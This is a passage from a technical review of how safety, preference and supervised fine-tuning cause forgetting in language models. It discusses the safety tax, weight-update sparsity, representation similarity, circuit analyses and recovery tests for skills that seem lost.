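Training on the original datasets reproduced the safety tax. Rewording the data removed more than half of the tax for DirectRefusal and R1-ACT, with almost the same level of safety. This agrees with the experiments on checkable tasks, in which data close to the model's own output generally caused less forgetting. However, rewording also replaced DirectRefusal's fixed sentence with more varied reasoning, which could have helped even if the wording had not been close to the model's own. STAR-1, which already contained careful reasoning about safety policies, benefited much less.

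Lost knowledge can't explain all of the measured tax. After training on the original R1-ACT data, the model scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, where guessing would give about 10%. Many of its replies must have lacked a usable answer, perhaps because it had learned to stop reasoning early, to refuse, or to write answers in a format that the scoring missed. The tests also cut replies off at 5,000 tokens, which may have ended some before they reached an answer.

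The training settings probably made the capability loss larger than necessary. Xie and colleagues found that 10 examples were enough to produce effective refusals, whereas Huang and colleagues used 1,000. Both groups trained for five passes at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Joshi and colleagues saw heavy forgetting from SFT at that rate, but it mostly disappeared at lower rates. Neither main comparison varies the learning rate, so a lower rate might achieve similar safety with much less capability loss.

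Huang and colleagues used only SFT and acknowledge that their findings may not apply to reinforcement learning. *SAVeR²* (2026) proposes safety training with GRPO and rewards that a program can check, and aims to leave general capability intact. It still begins with SFT to teach the model to reason about safety, and the other experiments suggest that this stage is the riskiest. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a slight loss remains despite earlier attempts to reduce the tax.

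### Online and offline preference data

Online preference training is on-policy, while offline training uses pairs collected beforehand. If on-policy data protect old skills, online training should cause less forgetting for the same preference gain. A direct test would be to train the same model both ways, with the same prompts and judge, and compare retention at equal win rates. None of the experiments in this section makes this comparison. Kim et al. and Fernando et al. trained on fixed pairs, and both safety-tax experiments used SFT.

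Theory gives another reason to expect online training to do better, besides the closeness to the base policy that Shenfeld and colleagues emphasise. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that GRPO replaces its training answers at every iteration, whereas DPO keeps the same ones. In offline DPO, each pass over the data lowers the probability of the same rejected answers, even as they become easier negatives. An online method would soon stop sampling those answers and so stop lowering their probability, which should limit the squeezing effect.

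Online sampling doesn't remove every risk, though. InstructGPT's alignment tax arose under PPO, which is on-policy. A model's answers to the same prompt may also be very similar, and Razin and colleagues found that similar pairs were the most likely to cause displacement. Their analysis applies to both online and offline pairs, so an online version of DPO could reduce squeezing and still move probability from a preferred answer to one with the opposite meaning.

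## Measurements of weights, representations and circuits

Benchmark scores and win rates measure what a model writes, and they can fall for many reasons. Researchers therefore also compare the model's internals before and after training, including its weights, its activations on the same text, and the components it uses for a task.

### What each measurement compares

The simplest measurement is the distance between the old and new weights, such as the square root of the summed squared differences. It needs no prompts, but it treats every weight as equally important. This probably explains why it predicted forgetting poorly both in ParityMNIST and in the learning-rate sweeps by Joshi and colleagues.

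Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes a text. Two models can hold the same information in rotated coordinates, so comparing activations one by one would exaggerate the difference. CKA instead compares how each model relates texts to one another. If X and Y hold the two models' activations for the same texts, with one row per text and the average row subtracted, then K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ are tables of similarities between texts, and

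CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ · ‖L‖)

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. A score of 1 means that the two sets of activations have the same geometry, apart from rotation and overall scale.

Suppose that texts about Lagos, Accra and photosynthesis have activations (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) in the base model. If fine-tuning rotates all three by the same angle, CKA stays at 1. If it instead moves the Accra text to (1, 0) and the photosynthesis text to (−2, 0), this layer no longer distinguishes Lagos from Accra, but CKA is still 18/(6√10) ≈ 0.95. A high score therefore doesn't show that a model has kept every fact, and a low score shows only that the geometry has changed, since the information may survive in another form.

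A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. A probe can also fail when the information is present but in a form too complex for it to detect.

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour. To find out which components a model uses, researchers have to intervene on them. They can switch off an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text) or replace its output with its output from another prompt, then check whether the answer changes. Each experiment shows what affects the answer under that particular intervention, and it can miss heads that back each other up, because switching off only one of them leaves the answer unchanged.

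### Similarity to the base model

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted to rule out a change of answer format as the only cause of lower benchmark scores after SFT. They ran random Wikipedia paragraphs, unrelated to the new task, through the base model and through SFT and reinforcement-learning models with similar accuracy on that task. They then compared the models' representations using a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of texts that are close neighbours in both models. Similarity to the base model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT.

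So SFT changed how the model represents ordinary text, which a change of format on a few benchmarks would not obviously do. The CKA score doesn't measure how much knowledge the model lost. In ParityMNIST, changes in activations predicted forgetting poorly, but those changes were measured as plain distances, which, unlike CKA, also count harmless rotations. None of these experiments tested whether CKA predicts forgetting across many runs.

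### Whether reinforcement learning changes only a few weights

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) suggested that reinforcement learning may preserve old abilities because it updates far fewer weights than SFT. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, they compared public models before and after training. Reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO and similar methods, left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for SFT.

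They also repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models matched or beat the originals on benchmarks, and every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value at the end of the first run. That is a loose match, since 0.0001 equals 200 full-sized updates at the learning rate they used.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity of the weight updates mainly to training on answers close to the model's own. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty and gradient clipping made almost no difference.

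Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the sparsity to rounding. They had trained their models in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. When they repeated the training in the more precise float32, the models performed identically and the sparsity disappeared.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculate that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears in bfloat16. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008. At a learning rate of 0.000003, which is typical for reinforcement learning, one update moves a weight by roughly the same amount, so it takes more than 20 updates in the same direction to change the stored value.

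Most training software accumulates small weight changes in a float32 copy, which it rounds to bfloat16 whenever the model runs. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same contrast in a 30-billion-parameter model under five kinds of reinforcement learning. Fewer than 1% of the bfloat16 weights changed between synchronisations, while over 99.4% of the float32 weights did.

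The share of weights counted as unchanged also depends on the tolerance used. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which hides real changes in very small weights. With a much stricter tolerance, the unchanged share in one of their PPO models drops from 81% to 52%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count, mostly on newer models, with a tolerance that scales with the size of each weight.

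| Study | What counts as unchanged | Reinforcement learning | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Within 0.00001 after the whole run | 68.5–96.0% | 6–15% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Same bfloat16 value after the whole run | 36–92% | 0.6–18.8% |
| Miahi and Belilovsky | Same bfloat16 value after one update | about 99% | – |

Reinforcement learning still appears to change fewer weights than SFT in the recount. The most likely reason is the learning rate, which usually has to be lower in reinforcement learning to keep training stable. Zhu and colleagues found that raising it removed most of the sparsity. Training on the model's own answers may also contribute, because updates that partly cancel each other out take longer to cross the rounding threshold. The answers don't have to be fresh, though, since more than 98.5% of the weights still stayed the same at each step when Miahi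 and Belilovsky sampled new ones only once every 32 updates.

Zhu and colleagues accept that rounding exaggerates the sparsity but argue that it hides a real preference for certain weights. Five reinforcement-learning runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms, changed overlapping sets of weights. In one layer, about 58% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with about 43% expected by chance. The runs tended not to change "principal" weights, which contribute most to the strongest patterns in each weight matrix. After the researchers rotated a layer's weights without changing the model's outputs, the overlap in that layer fell to chance level.

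Rounding could produce much of this pattern by itself. All five runs started from the same weights, and small weights change visibly after fewer updates than large ones, so the runs should overlap. Principal weights tend to be large, so rounding is more likely to hide changes to them. Rotating a layer also changes which of its weights are small. Repeating the overlap test on float32 weights would show how much of the overlap comes from rounding.

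Whatever determines where the updates land, sparsity is a poor explanation for retention. Float32 training removed it without changing performance.

### Changes from layer to layer

Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed a similar share of the weights in almost every layer, apart from the small normalisation layers, which hardly changed. This gives little support for the idea that forgetting comes from damage in a few layers, which developers could freeze to prevent it. The updates to each weight matrix also had nearly full rank, so they were not confined to a few directions. Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates for supervised fine-tuning as well.

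*Sparsity Curse* (2026) also reports fairly even changes across the middle layers of 7-billion-parameter models. It found that SFT, unlike reinforcement learning, substantially changed the output head, the last part of the network, which turns activations into a score for each token. Since every answer passes through the output head, changes there could affect subjects unrelated to the training data.

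Zhu and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into directions of different strength, to measure how far training turned the strongest directions. This measure is more informative than a count. In Qwen 3 models, SFT turned these directions much further than reinforcement learning did and changed their strengths more, in layers throughout the network. One comparison used 14-billion-parameter models with similar mathematics scores, so how much each model learned doesn't fully explain the difference.

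It may still be a matter of how far the weights moved. Zhu and colleagues cite a theorem that limits the rotation:

sin θ ≤ ‖change in the weights‖ / gap

where θ is the largest angle of rotation and the gap is the difference in strength between the weakest direction in the chosen group and the next one outside it. With an invented gap of 0.5, a change of 0.05 can turn the directions by at most 6°, while a change of 0.25 can turn them by up to 30°. Gentle SFT should therefore also cause little rotation. The comparisons don't match the methods on learning rate or on the size of the weight change, so they can't show that reinforcement learning is special in this respect.

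*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundstrom-Imanov, 2026) is the most ambitious layer-by-layer study and the least reliable. It claims to locate the damage inside ten open-weight models and also measures how the outputs of ten closed models changed. The paper's identifier dates from January 2026, but its text covers models available in June, which a later revision could explain. More seriously, it reports how the closed models, including Claude Fable 5, performed after three rounds of fine-tuning, without explaining how an outside researcher could have trained them. It also describes the learning rate as both constant and decaying. Its figures are not usable evidence until someone clears up these points.

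### Circuits after SFT and reinforcement learning

In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) asked whether reinforcement learning retains more because it preserves the base model's circuits. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on science questions and tested its old skills on the same six benchmarks as *RL's Razor*. For reinforcement learning, they used a variant of GRPO with 64 answers per prompt, right-or-wrong rewards and no KL penalty.

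To find the circuit, they used pairs of chemistry prompts that differed in one respect, such as the molecule in question. While the model processed the first prompt, they replaced the output of some attention heads with the output those heads gave for the second. The aim was to find a small set of heads that was enough to change the answer. Each head h has a mask value m(h) between 0 (keep the original output) and 1 (replace it), and the search minimises

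−log p(target answer) + λ · Σ m(h)

where λ is the cost of including a head. Once the masks have settled at 0 or 1, a head should remain in the circuit only if it raises the log-probability of the target answer by more than λ. The size of a circuit therefore depends on λ as well as on the model.

They ran the search separately for the base, SFT and reinforcement-learning models. The chance column below shows the overlap expected if the tuned model's circuit were picked at random from the model's 576 heads.

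| Model | Heads in the circuit | Base circuit kept | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 297 | – | – |
| SFT | about 265 | 52% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning | about 296 | 68% | 51% |

SFT and reinforcement learning kept similar shares of the base circuit when accuracy on the new task was low, but the gap grew as accuracy rose. Above 65% accuracy, SFT kept much less. In the most accurate runs, SFT kept 63.5% of the circuit after one pass through the data and 59.0% after two, while reinforcement learning kept 69.8% and then 72.5%. Rojas Nunez and colleagues suggest that continued reinforcement learning may restore parts of the circuit that earlier training had disrupted.

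SFT also produced a cluster of individually important heads. Disrupting one of them made the answers worse, and keeping only that one preserved much of the behaviour. After reinforcement learning, importance was spread more evenly across heads, as in the base model. For both methods, the correlation between a head's importance before training and the change in its mask was close to zero, so neither specifically altered the heads that had mattered most.

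Most surprisingly, the reinforcement-learning model retained more of its old skills even though its KL from the base policy was larger than the SFT model's. This counts against KL as a general predictor of forgetting, but it doesn't directly test the law in *RL's Razor*. Rojas Nunez and colleagues measured KL(base ‖ trained) on prompts from the old tasks, whereas the law uses prompts from the new task. The choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the result, though, because in *OPDArena*, changes in predictions on old tasks tracked forgetting better than changes on the new task did.

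A model can have a large KL without forgetting if training has made it more confident. Suppose a base policy gives the right answer to an old question with probability 0.7 and a wrong one with probability 0.3. If training raises the probability of the right answer to 0.999, KL(base ‖ trained) is about 1.46 nats. If training lowers it to 0.4, making the wrong answer more likely, the KL is only 0.18 nats. Reinforcement learning often concentrates probability on a few answers, so this could explain the result, but the paper gives neither the KL values nor the benchmark scores needed to check.

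The circuit evidence has several other weaknesses:

- The reinforcement-learning model started from the SFT model, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by reinforcement learning. If so, the second stage must have repaired some of the damage from the first, which is different from avoiding it.
- The circuits are for the new chemistry task. The heads behind commonsense reasoning or factual recall may have fared differently.
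- The base circuit includes more than half of all heads, so even unrelated circuits would overlap a great deal. SFT's overlap is only 6 points above chance, while reinforcement learning's is 17 points above.
- There is no estimate of how far two searches on the same model would agree, which makes the 2.7-point recovery between passes hard to interpret.

The study covers one 3-billion-parameter model and leaves out the feed-forward layers, where earlier research located much of a model's factual knowledge. It shows that one model can move further in KL than another and still forget less. Whether preserved circuits cause the better retention remains a hypothesis. A stronger test would be to identify the attention heads behind an old skill before fine-tuning, then check whether damage to those heads predicts the loss of that skill.

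### What preference and safety training change

Most of these measurements come from models trained on mathematics, science or programming. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary alignment. They compared pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their instruct versions and with versions given only SFT after pretraining.

They first asked whether alignment moves factual knowledge to a different part of the network. They gave each model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced the activation at one layer and word position with the activation from a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France". If this pushes the model's verdict from "false" towards "true", that layer and position carry relevant knowledge. Repeating the test at every layer and position shows where the knowledge matters.

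The maps for the pretrained and instruct Llama models correlated at 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements, including one of facts taken from the SFT data. These correlations probably overstate the similarity, because Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the scale to zero, and most positions matter little in either model. At individual positions, the maps differed by up to half the full scale.

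Du and colleagues then moved activations between models. Activations from the pretrained model almost always worked in the aligned one, but activations from the aligned model often failed in the pretrained one. They conclude that alignment keeps the old representations usable and adds new ones. This is encouraging for retention, but the test used simple, unambiguous statements and averaged the results over each set, so it could easily miss the loss of a few individual facts.

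They also looked for directions in the activations that correspond to truthfulness and refusal. The truthfulness direction runs from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones. It was very similar before and after alignment, and the pretrained model's direction could still influence the aligned model's judgements of truth. The refusal direction changed. The aligned model's direction worked in the pretrained model, but the pretrained model's direction had little effect in the aligned model.

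In the bleach example, the model could therefore still represent "chloramine" as the right answer while a separate signal makes it refuse. This is an inference, because Du and colleagues did not test whether aligned models still represent the answers to questions they refuse.

An earlier study, *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024), found that safety training separates the activations for safe and unsafe prompts into distinct clusters. It found this in both a small model trained on artificial data and Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models. The artificial setup is better evidence about safety training itself, because the chat models had also learned to follow instructions and hold conversations.

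Fewer studies examine what preference training changes. In a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues, cited by Du and colleagues, DPO made a model less toxic without removing the internal vectors that promote toxic text; the model learned small offsets that bypassed them. Zhu and colleagues found that DPO and SimPO barely rotated the strongest directions in the weights of Llama 3 8B Instruct. That model was already aligned, so the result doesn't show how much the first round of alignment had changed its weights.

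## Recovery tests: whether forgotten skills are erased or harder to reach

Recovery tests use a model's behaviour to check whether a forgotten skill has been erased or is only harder to reach, which internal measurements alone can't show. Researchers take a model that fails at something it used to do, then change the prompt, add a few examples, or briefly train the model on other material, and test it again. If the skill comes back and nothing in the intervention could have taught it, the weights must still have held it.

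A failed recovery is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If the aligned model in the bleach example doesn't answer "chloramine" to any of ten wordings of the question, the fact may be gone, or another wording might have worked.

The idea that forgotten skills may still be stored is older than language models. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) traces it to psychologists' distinction between stored and accessible memories, and to small neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s that relearned old associations quickly. In some of those networks, training on unrelated associations was enough to bring back forgotten ones.

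### A wrong guess about the task

In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed one way a model could lose access to a skill it still has. A model has to infer from the prompt which task it faces, and fine-tuning biases that inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. The model may then stop applying the skill where it is needed.

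They study this in linear regression, where the guess is an explicit probability. In an invented version, each prompt contains several pairs of x and y, and the model has to predict y for a new x. Pretraining included fixed-slope problems, in which the slope is always 2, and free-slope problems, in which the model has to estimate the slope from the pairs. If g is the probability that the problem has a fixed slope and m is the slope estimated from the pairs, the best prediction uses a slope of

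g · 2 + (1 − g) · m

Suppose m is 1 and the pairs are four times as likely under a free-slope problem as under a fixed-slope one. If both kinds were equally common in pretraining, g is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 and the model uses a slope of 1.2. Fine-tuning on fixed-slope problems alone might shift the prior odds to 99 to 1 in their favour. Then g is 99/(99 + 4) ≈ 0.96 and the slope is 1.96. The model seems to have forgotten regression, although its estimate of m is still correct.

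This suggests testing the skill with a prompt that still requires it but is less like the fine-tuning data. If the new pairs are 10,000 times as likely under a free slope, g falls to about 0.01 and the slope returns to 1.01, with no change to the weights. For a model fine-tuned mainly on English, a translated question might be such a prompt. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* cites Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan for the finding that language models recover lost capabilities with a different prompt, which is direct evidence of access loss for those capabilities. Failure on a translated prompt is harder to interpret, because the model may just be weaker in the other language.

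Instruction tuning deliberately shifts a model toward treating most text as a request. This could account for some of the lower scores on sentence-completion tests such as HellaSwag, where the right response is to continue the text.

### Collapse and recovery with invented biographies

With a real pretrained model, it is hard to be sure what it knew beforehand and what the recovery step taught it. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing all the facts. They made up 200,000 people, each with a birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. A model with random initial weights went through three stages:

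1. It learned short biographies of 100,000 of these people by next-token prediction.
2. It learned to answer questions about people from the same group, such as "What major did Curtis Chase Emley study?"
3. It learned to answer the same kinds of questions about 20,000 new people.

Within the first 150 updates of the last stage, accuracy on questions about the earlier people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To test recovery, Zheng and colleagues took checkpoints from throughout training, trained each for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. After this retraining, accuracy was close to 100% for the checkpoint at update 150 and 96% for the one at the end of the stage.

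The held-out half makes this convincing. Apart from the place of work, which follows from the employer, the attributes are independent of each other and of everyone else's, so learning one person's major gives no clue to another's. A model that had learned only how to answer such questions would have to guess among 100 majors, 200 birth cities or 300 universities, and would be right about 1% of the time at best. The score before recovery is the average probability of the correct first token, while the score afterwards counts only fully correct answers. The second measure is stricter, so the difference in measures does not exaggerate the recovery.

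Zheng and colleagues call this pattern spurious forgetting. They attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", meaning a model's ability to apply what it knows to a task. This sense of alignment is unrelated to human preferences. The old and new questions had the same wording, so a change of answer format can't explain the collapse. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* suggests that one form of the problem is a shift towards the new answers.

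A simple invented formula shows why practice on half of the facts could restore the rest. Let the right answer's lead over its best rival be

a − s

where a is the strength of the individual fact and s is a suppression that all the old facts share. If a is 3 and s rises to 5, every old answer fails. Retraining on any of the old facts lowers s for all of them, and once s is back to 0 the lead is 3 again. If a itself has fallen to zero, removing the suppression does not help. Facts with a small a would be the first to go, and rare facts are the obvious candidates.

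Unstable early training doesn't seem to cause the collapse. With the AdamW optimizer, a lower learning rate delayed it but didn't prevent it. The collapse came after about 200 updates at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 600 at 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 1,000 at 5 × 10⁻⁷. The gentle runs by Joshi and colleagues allowed far more weight movement than these did but caused little forgetting. The biography model may be unusually fragile because it has learned little besides the biographies. The amount of new data also mattered, since the effect was slight when each new task covered only 20 people.

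Zheng and colleagues tested two remedies that only partly prevented the forgetting. After the last stage, accuracy on the old questions was 11% with plain fine-tuning, 44% when they froze the lowest layers, and 77% when they mixed 20% of the old questions into the training data. A short retraining after plain fine-tuning brought accuracy back to 96%, higher than either remedy achieved. This suggests that much of the loss that remained with the remedies was also knowledge that had become harder to reach rather than erased.

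Zheng and colleagues found similar but looser evidence in a real model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. When they trained it on eight tasks in turn, its accuracy on some earlier tasks fell, occasionally to zero, and rebounded during training on later ones. These skills came from fine-tuning, though, so the result is weak evidence about pretrained knowledge. The biography result is limited too, because that model had learned the facts very thoroughly. By a rough count, it read each one several hundred times in pretraining.

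### Answers in the wrong format

Access loss is easiest to recognise when a model has learned one form of answer and gives it everywhere. *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (2022) calls this format specialisation. This constructed example shows how a model might respond before and after fine-tuning on numbered multiple-choice questions:

| Prompt | Answer before | Answer after |
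|---|---|---|
| What is the capital city of Japan? | Tokyo | 2 |
| What is the capital city of Japan? 1. Kyoto 2. Nara 3. Okinawa 4. Tokyo | Tokyo | 4 |

A benchmark with open questions would count the fact as forgotten, but the second prompt shows that the model still knows it.

The 2022 paper found that format specialisation tends to arise at the start of fine-tuning, as the collapse did in the biography experiment. Its remedy is to first train a set of vectors, placed before the prompt, to learn the format while the model's weights stay fixed, and then to train the weights. The order matters because training the vectors and weights together still caused severe loss of the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt.

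Some of these losses are artefacts of the test. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to reason in Greek scored 3 points lower on commonsense accuracy in all 12 runs, but the drop depended on how the test elicited their answers. Repeating an experiment does not expose this kind of error, because every run uses the same test.

Learning a style can also change the content of an answer. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, analyse a small classifier in which several tokens express each answer, as "4" and "four" do. A token's score is the sum of a part for its meaning and a part for its style, and the classifier outputs the token with the highest total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right answer is yes:

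| Token | Meaning | Style | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Yep | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| No | 0.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Nope | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The classifier outputs "Nope", although the part for meaning still favours yes. Liang and colleagues prove that SFT on answers from a teacher who is always right can cause such errors on an old task, while reinforcement learning with a reward for meaning alone causes none. The proof assumes that the classifier starts with no preference between styles, that the teacher's style preference is stronger for one of the two answers and that SFT is brief. A pretrained language model starts with strong style preferences, so it doesn't meet the first condition.

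### Instruction vectors

In *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured knowledge separately from instruction following by testing the same material in two forms. For instance, the model had to complete "The capital city of Japan is" in the plain form and pick the right option from a numbered list in the instruction form. After they trained Llama 2 7B Chat on six tasks in turn, its average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by 10.2 points in the instruction form and rose by 1.9 points in the plain form. The plain test only required the model to rank the right answer above the alternatives, so it could miss facts that had weakened but still ranked first.

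They then tried to restore the lost skill from inside the network. An instruction vector is a set of numbers that represents the task, such as answering a multiple-choice question, and is the same for every question in that task. To find one, Jiang and colleagues gave the model prompts with ten worked examples and averaged the output of each attention head at the last token. They judged a head's importance by

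P(right answer with the head's average output inserted) − P(right answer without it)

on prompts whose examples had shuffled, mostly wrong answers. The vector is the sum of the average outputs of ten important heads. Adding it to the activations at one layer should tell the model what kind of task it faces.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with five options, the fine-tuned model scored 3%. Guessing would score about 20%, so the model presumably gave few usable answers. Ten worked examples in the prompt raised the score to only 15%. With the instruction vector, the fine-tuned model scored 49% when the vector came from the original model and 47% when it came from the fine-tuned model itself.

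One vector shared by all questions can't contain the answer to each of them, so the fine-tuned weights must still have held most of the knowledge needed. The result also shows why failed recoveries prove little, because if the experiment had stopped after the ten worked examples, most of the skill would have seemed gone. Jiang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly adds new ways of processing on top of the old ones without deleting them, though they tested only one model, fine-tuned with LoRA.

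### Problems that earlier checkpoints solved

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, looked for lost skills by testing models repeatedly during training. They trained three Qwen 2.5 models on about 4,000 mathematics problems, using GRPO and SFT in separate runs, and saved eight checkpoints per run. Their temporal forgetting score is the share of benchmark questions that an earlier checkpoint answered correctly but the final one did not. The score ranged from 6.4% to 56.1%, and its average over three benchmarks was 4 to 7 percentage points higher after SFT than after GRPO.

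The highest temporal forgetting scores, 38.9% to 56.1% on GPQA, are the least informative because random guessing would produce an even higher score. Each GPQA question has four options, so a model that guessed afresh at each of eight checkpoints would be right at least once on 1 − 0.75⁸ ≈ 90% of questions and right at the end on 25%, for a score of 65%. Guessing can't explain much of the 6.4% to 29.8% on MATH-500, which requires written answers, but small fluctuations around the threshold for a correct answer could.

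A comparison with equal numbers of attempts is better evidence. Li and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem, either all from the final checkpoint or spread across all eight checkpoints, and counted a problem as solved if any answer was right. Spreading the answers raised the share of problems solved by 4 percentage points on AIME 2025, 13 on AMC and more than 19 on AIME 2024, though the AIME 2024 gain is only about six problems.

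Splitting attempts between checkpoints helps when they are good at different problems. If the final checkpoint never solves a problem and an earlier one solves it 30% of the time, eight attempts with the final checkpoint will all fail, but four attempts with each have a 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76 probability of solving it at least once.

This method recovers the solution from old weights, so it doesn't show whether the final weights still hold it. It is more relevant that the model's answers to many questions switched back and forth between right and wrong during training. A skill that returns after a little more training on other problems was probably never erased. But these reasoning skills were changing throughout training, and a model can work out a mathematics problem from scratch, which it can't do with someone's date of birth.

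### Stored knowledge or easy learning

When retraining on forgotten material quickly restores it, the knowledge may have survived in the weights, or the material may be easy to learn. To tell these apart, researchers can give the same model equal training on similar facts it never knew.

Suppose that 20 updates on forgotten facts raise accuracy on them from 5% to 90%. If 20 updates on new facts of the same kind raise accuracy to 85%, nearly all of the apparent recovery is ordinary learning. If the new facts reach only 15%, most of it comes from something that the model had kept. The saving can also be expressed in time, as

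1 − (updates to relearn old facts) / (updates to learn new facts)

which is 0.8 if the old facts take 20 updates and the new ones take 100. The two sets have to be equally difficult. With invented facts, researchers can ensure this by pretraining one model on set A and another on set B, then testing both models on both sets.

Many studies use a weaker control, a network that starts from random weights. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), small models trained on artificial grammars lost a pretraining skill through fine-tuning. When the skill was closely related to the fine-tuning task, they recovered it in 100 to 1,000 updates, far fewer than the control needed. But a random network also has to learn everything else about the data, so a fine-tuned model's faster progress does not necessarily come from remnants of the lost skill.

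*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), a study of robot-control models, compares the training steps a model needs to relearn a task with the steps it first needed to learn it. The pretrained model regained its best performance in under 10% of the original steps, while a model without pretraining often needed at least as many steps as before. Because the pretrained model is compared with itself, a general ability to learn quickly can't explain its faster relearning, although practice on the tasks in between might have contributed.

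*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tests whether a model can recover a mathematical reasoning skill that it learned from repeated solutions and then lost during instruction tuning. After training on the base model's own correct solutions to new problems, the model regained at least as much of the skill as the researchers had predicted. The same data changed the score of a comparison model, used as a ceiling, by at most 0.6 points. This makes it less likely that the data taught something new, although a model near its ceiling has little room to improve.

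The most useful result on erasure comes from *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026). Fine-tuning taught a network to stop using some rules of an artificial grammar, and the paper measured how long the network took to relearn them from different points in the fine-tuning. After short fine-tuning, it relearned the rules at the top three of four levels faster than a randomly initialized network learned them, with the largest advantage at the top level. The longer the fine-tuning, the longer relearning took, and from the latest point the network kept an advantage only on the top-level rules.

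By that point, the network's internal representations of the missing rules had also disappeared, which is evidence that the rules were erased. Slow relearning alone would not prove erasure, because the network must also undo its new behavior. For this reason, the lowest-level rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch, even after brief fine-tuning.

The two readings are therefore compatible. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* likewise separates a loss of access shared by all old facts (s in the formula above) from a slower erosion of each one (a). A sudden collapse early in training is probably access loss, and a gradual decline that no recovery attempt reverses is more likely to be erasure. Erosion seems to set in much sooner in some models than in others. The biography model lost only about 4% of its facts over 62,500 updates, while the grammar network eventually lost most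 of its advantage. Neither experiment shows how long erosion would take in a large language model.

### Preference-trained and safety-trained models

Few recovery tests have been run on aligned models. The closest is *CapTrack* (2026), which studies further training on legal and medical material. DPO after instruction fine-tuning restored some of the capabilities lost during fine-tuning, mainly in a group labelled WILL, which appears to cover a model's default behaviour. In one comparison, average forgetting was under 3% with DPO and 12.7% with instruction fine-tuning. DPO is a poor way to teach facts, so the partial recovery suggests that the lost capabilities had become harder to reach rather than erased. But the study did not test whether the same amount of DPO could teach behaviour that the model never had, so the preference pairs may have taught some of the recovered behaviour anew.

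None of these experiments tests recovery after safety training, where it matters most for interpreting the safety tax. The models from *Safety Tax* would be good candidates for such a test. SFT on short refusals wiped out the gains in competition mathematics that s1.1-32B had made through reasoning training. Researchers could give the same small set of worked problems to the refusal-trained model and to the original Qwen 32B Instruct, which never had that reasoning training, and then test both on new problems. If only the refusal-trained model scored nearly as high as s1.1-32B did before refusal training, safety training would have left most of the reasoning skill in place.

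## Factual-recall tests and the loss of rare knowledge

The model in the experiment on spurious forgetting was trained on every fact several hundred times. In web text, some facts appear in thousands of documents and others in only one or two, and there are good reasons to expect alignment to damage recall of the rare ones first. There is little direct evidence on this, partly because few recall tests group their questions by how rare the facts are.

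### How researchers measure rarity

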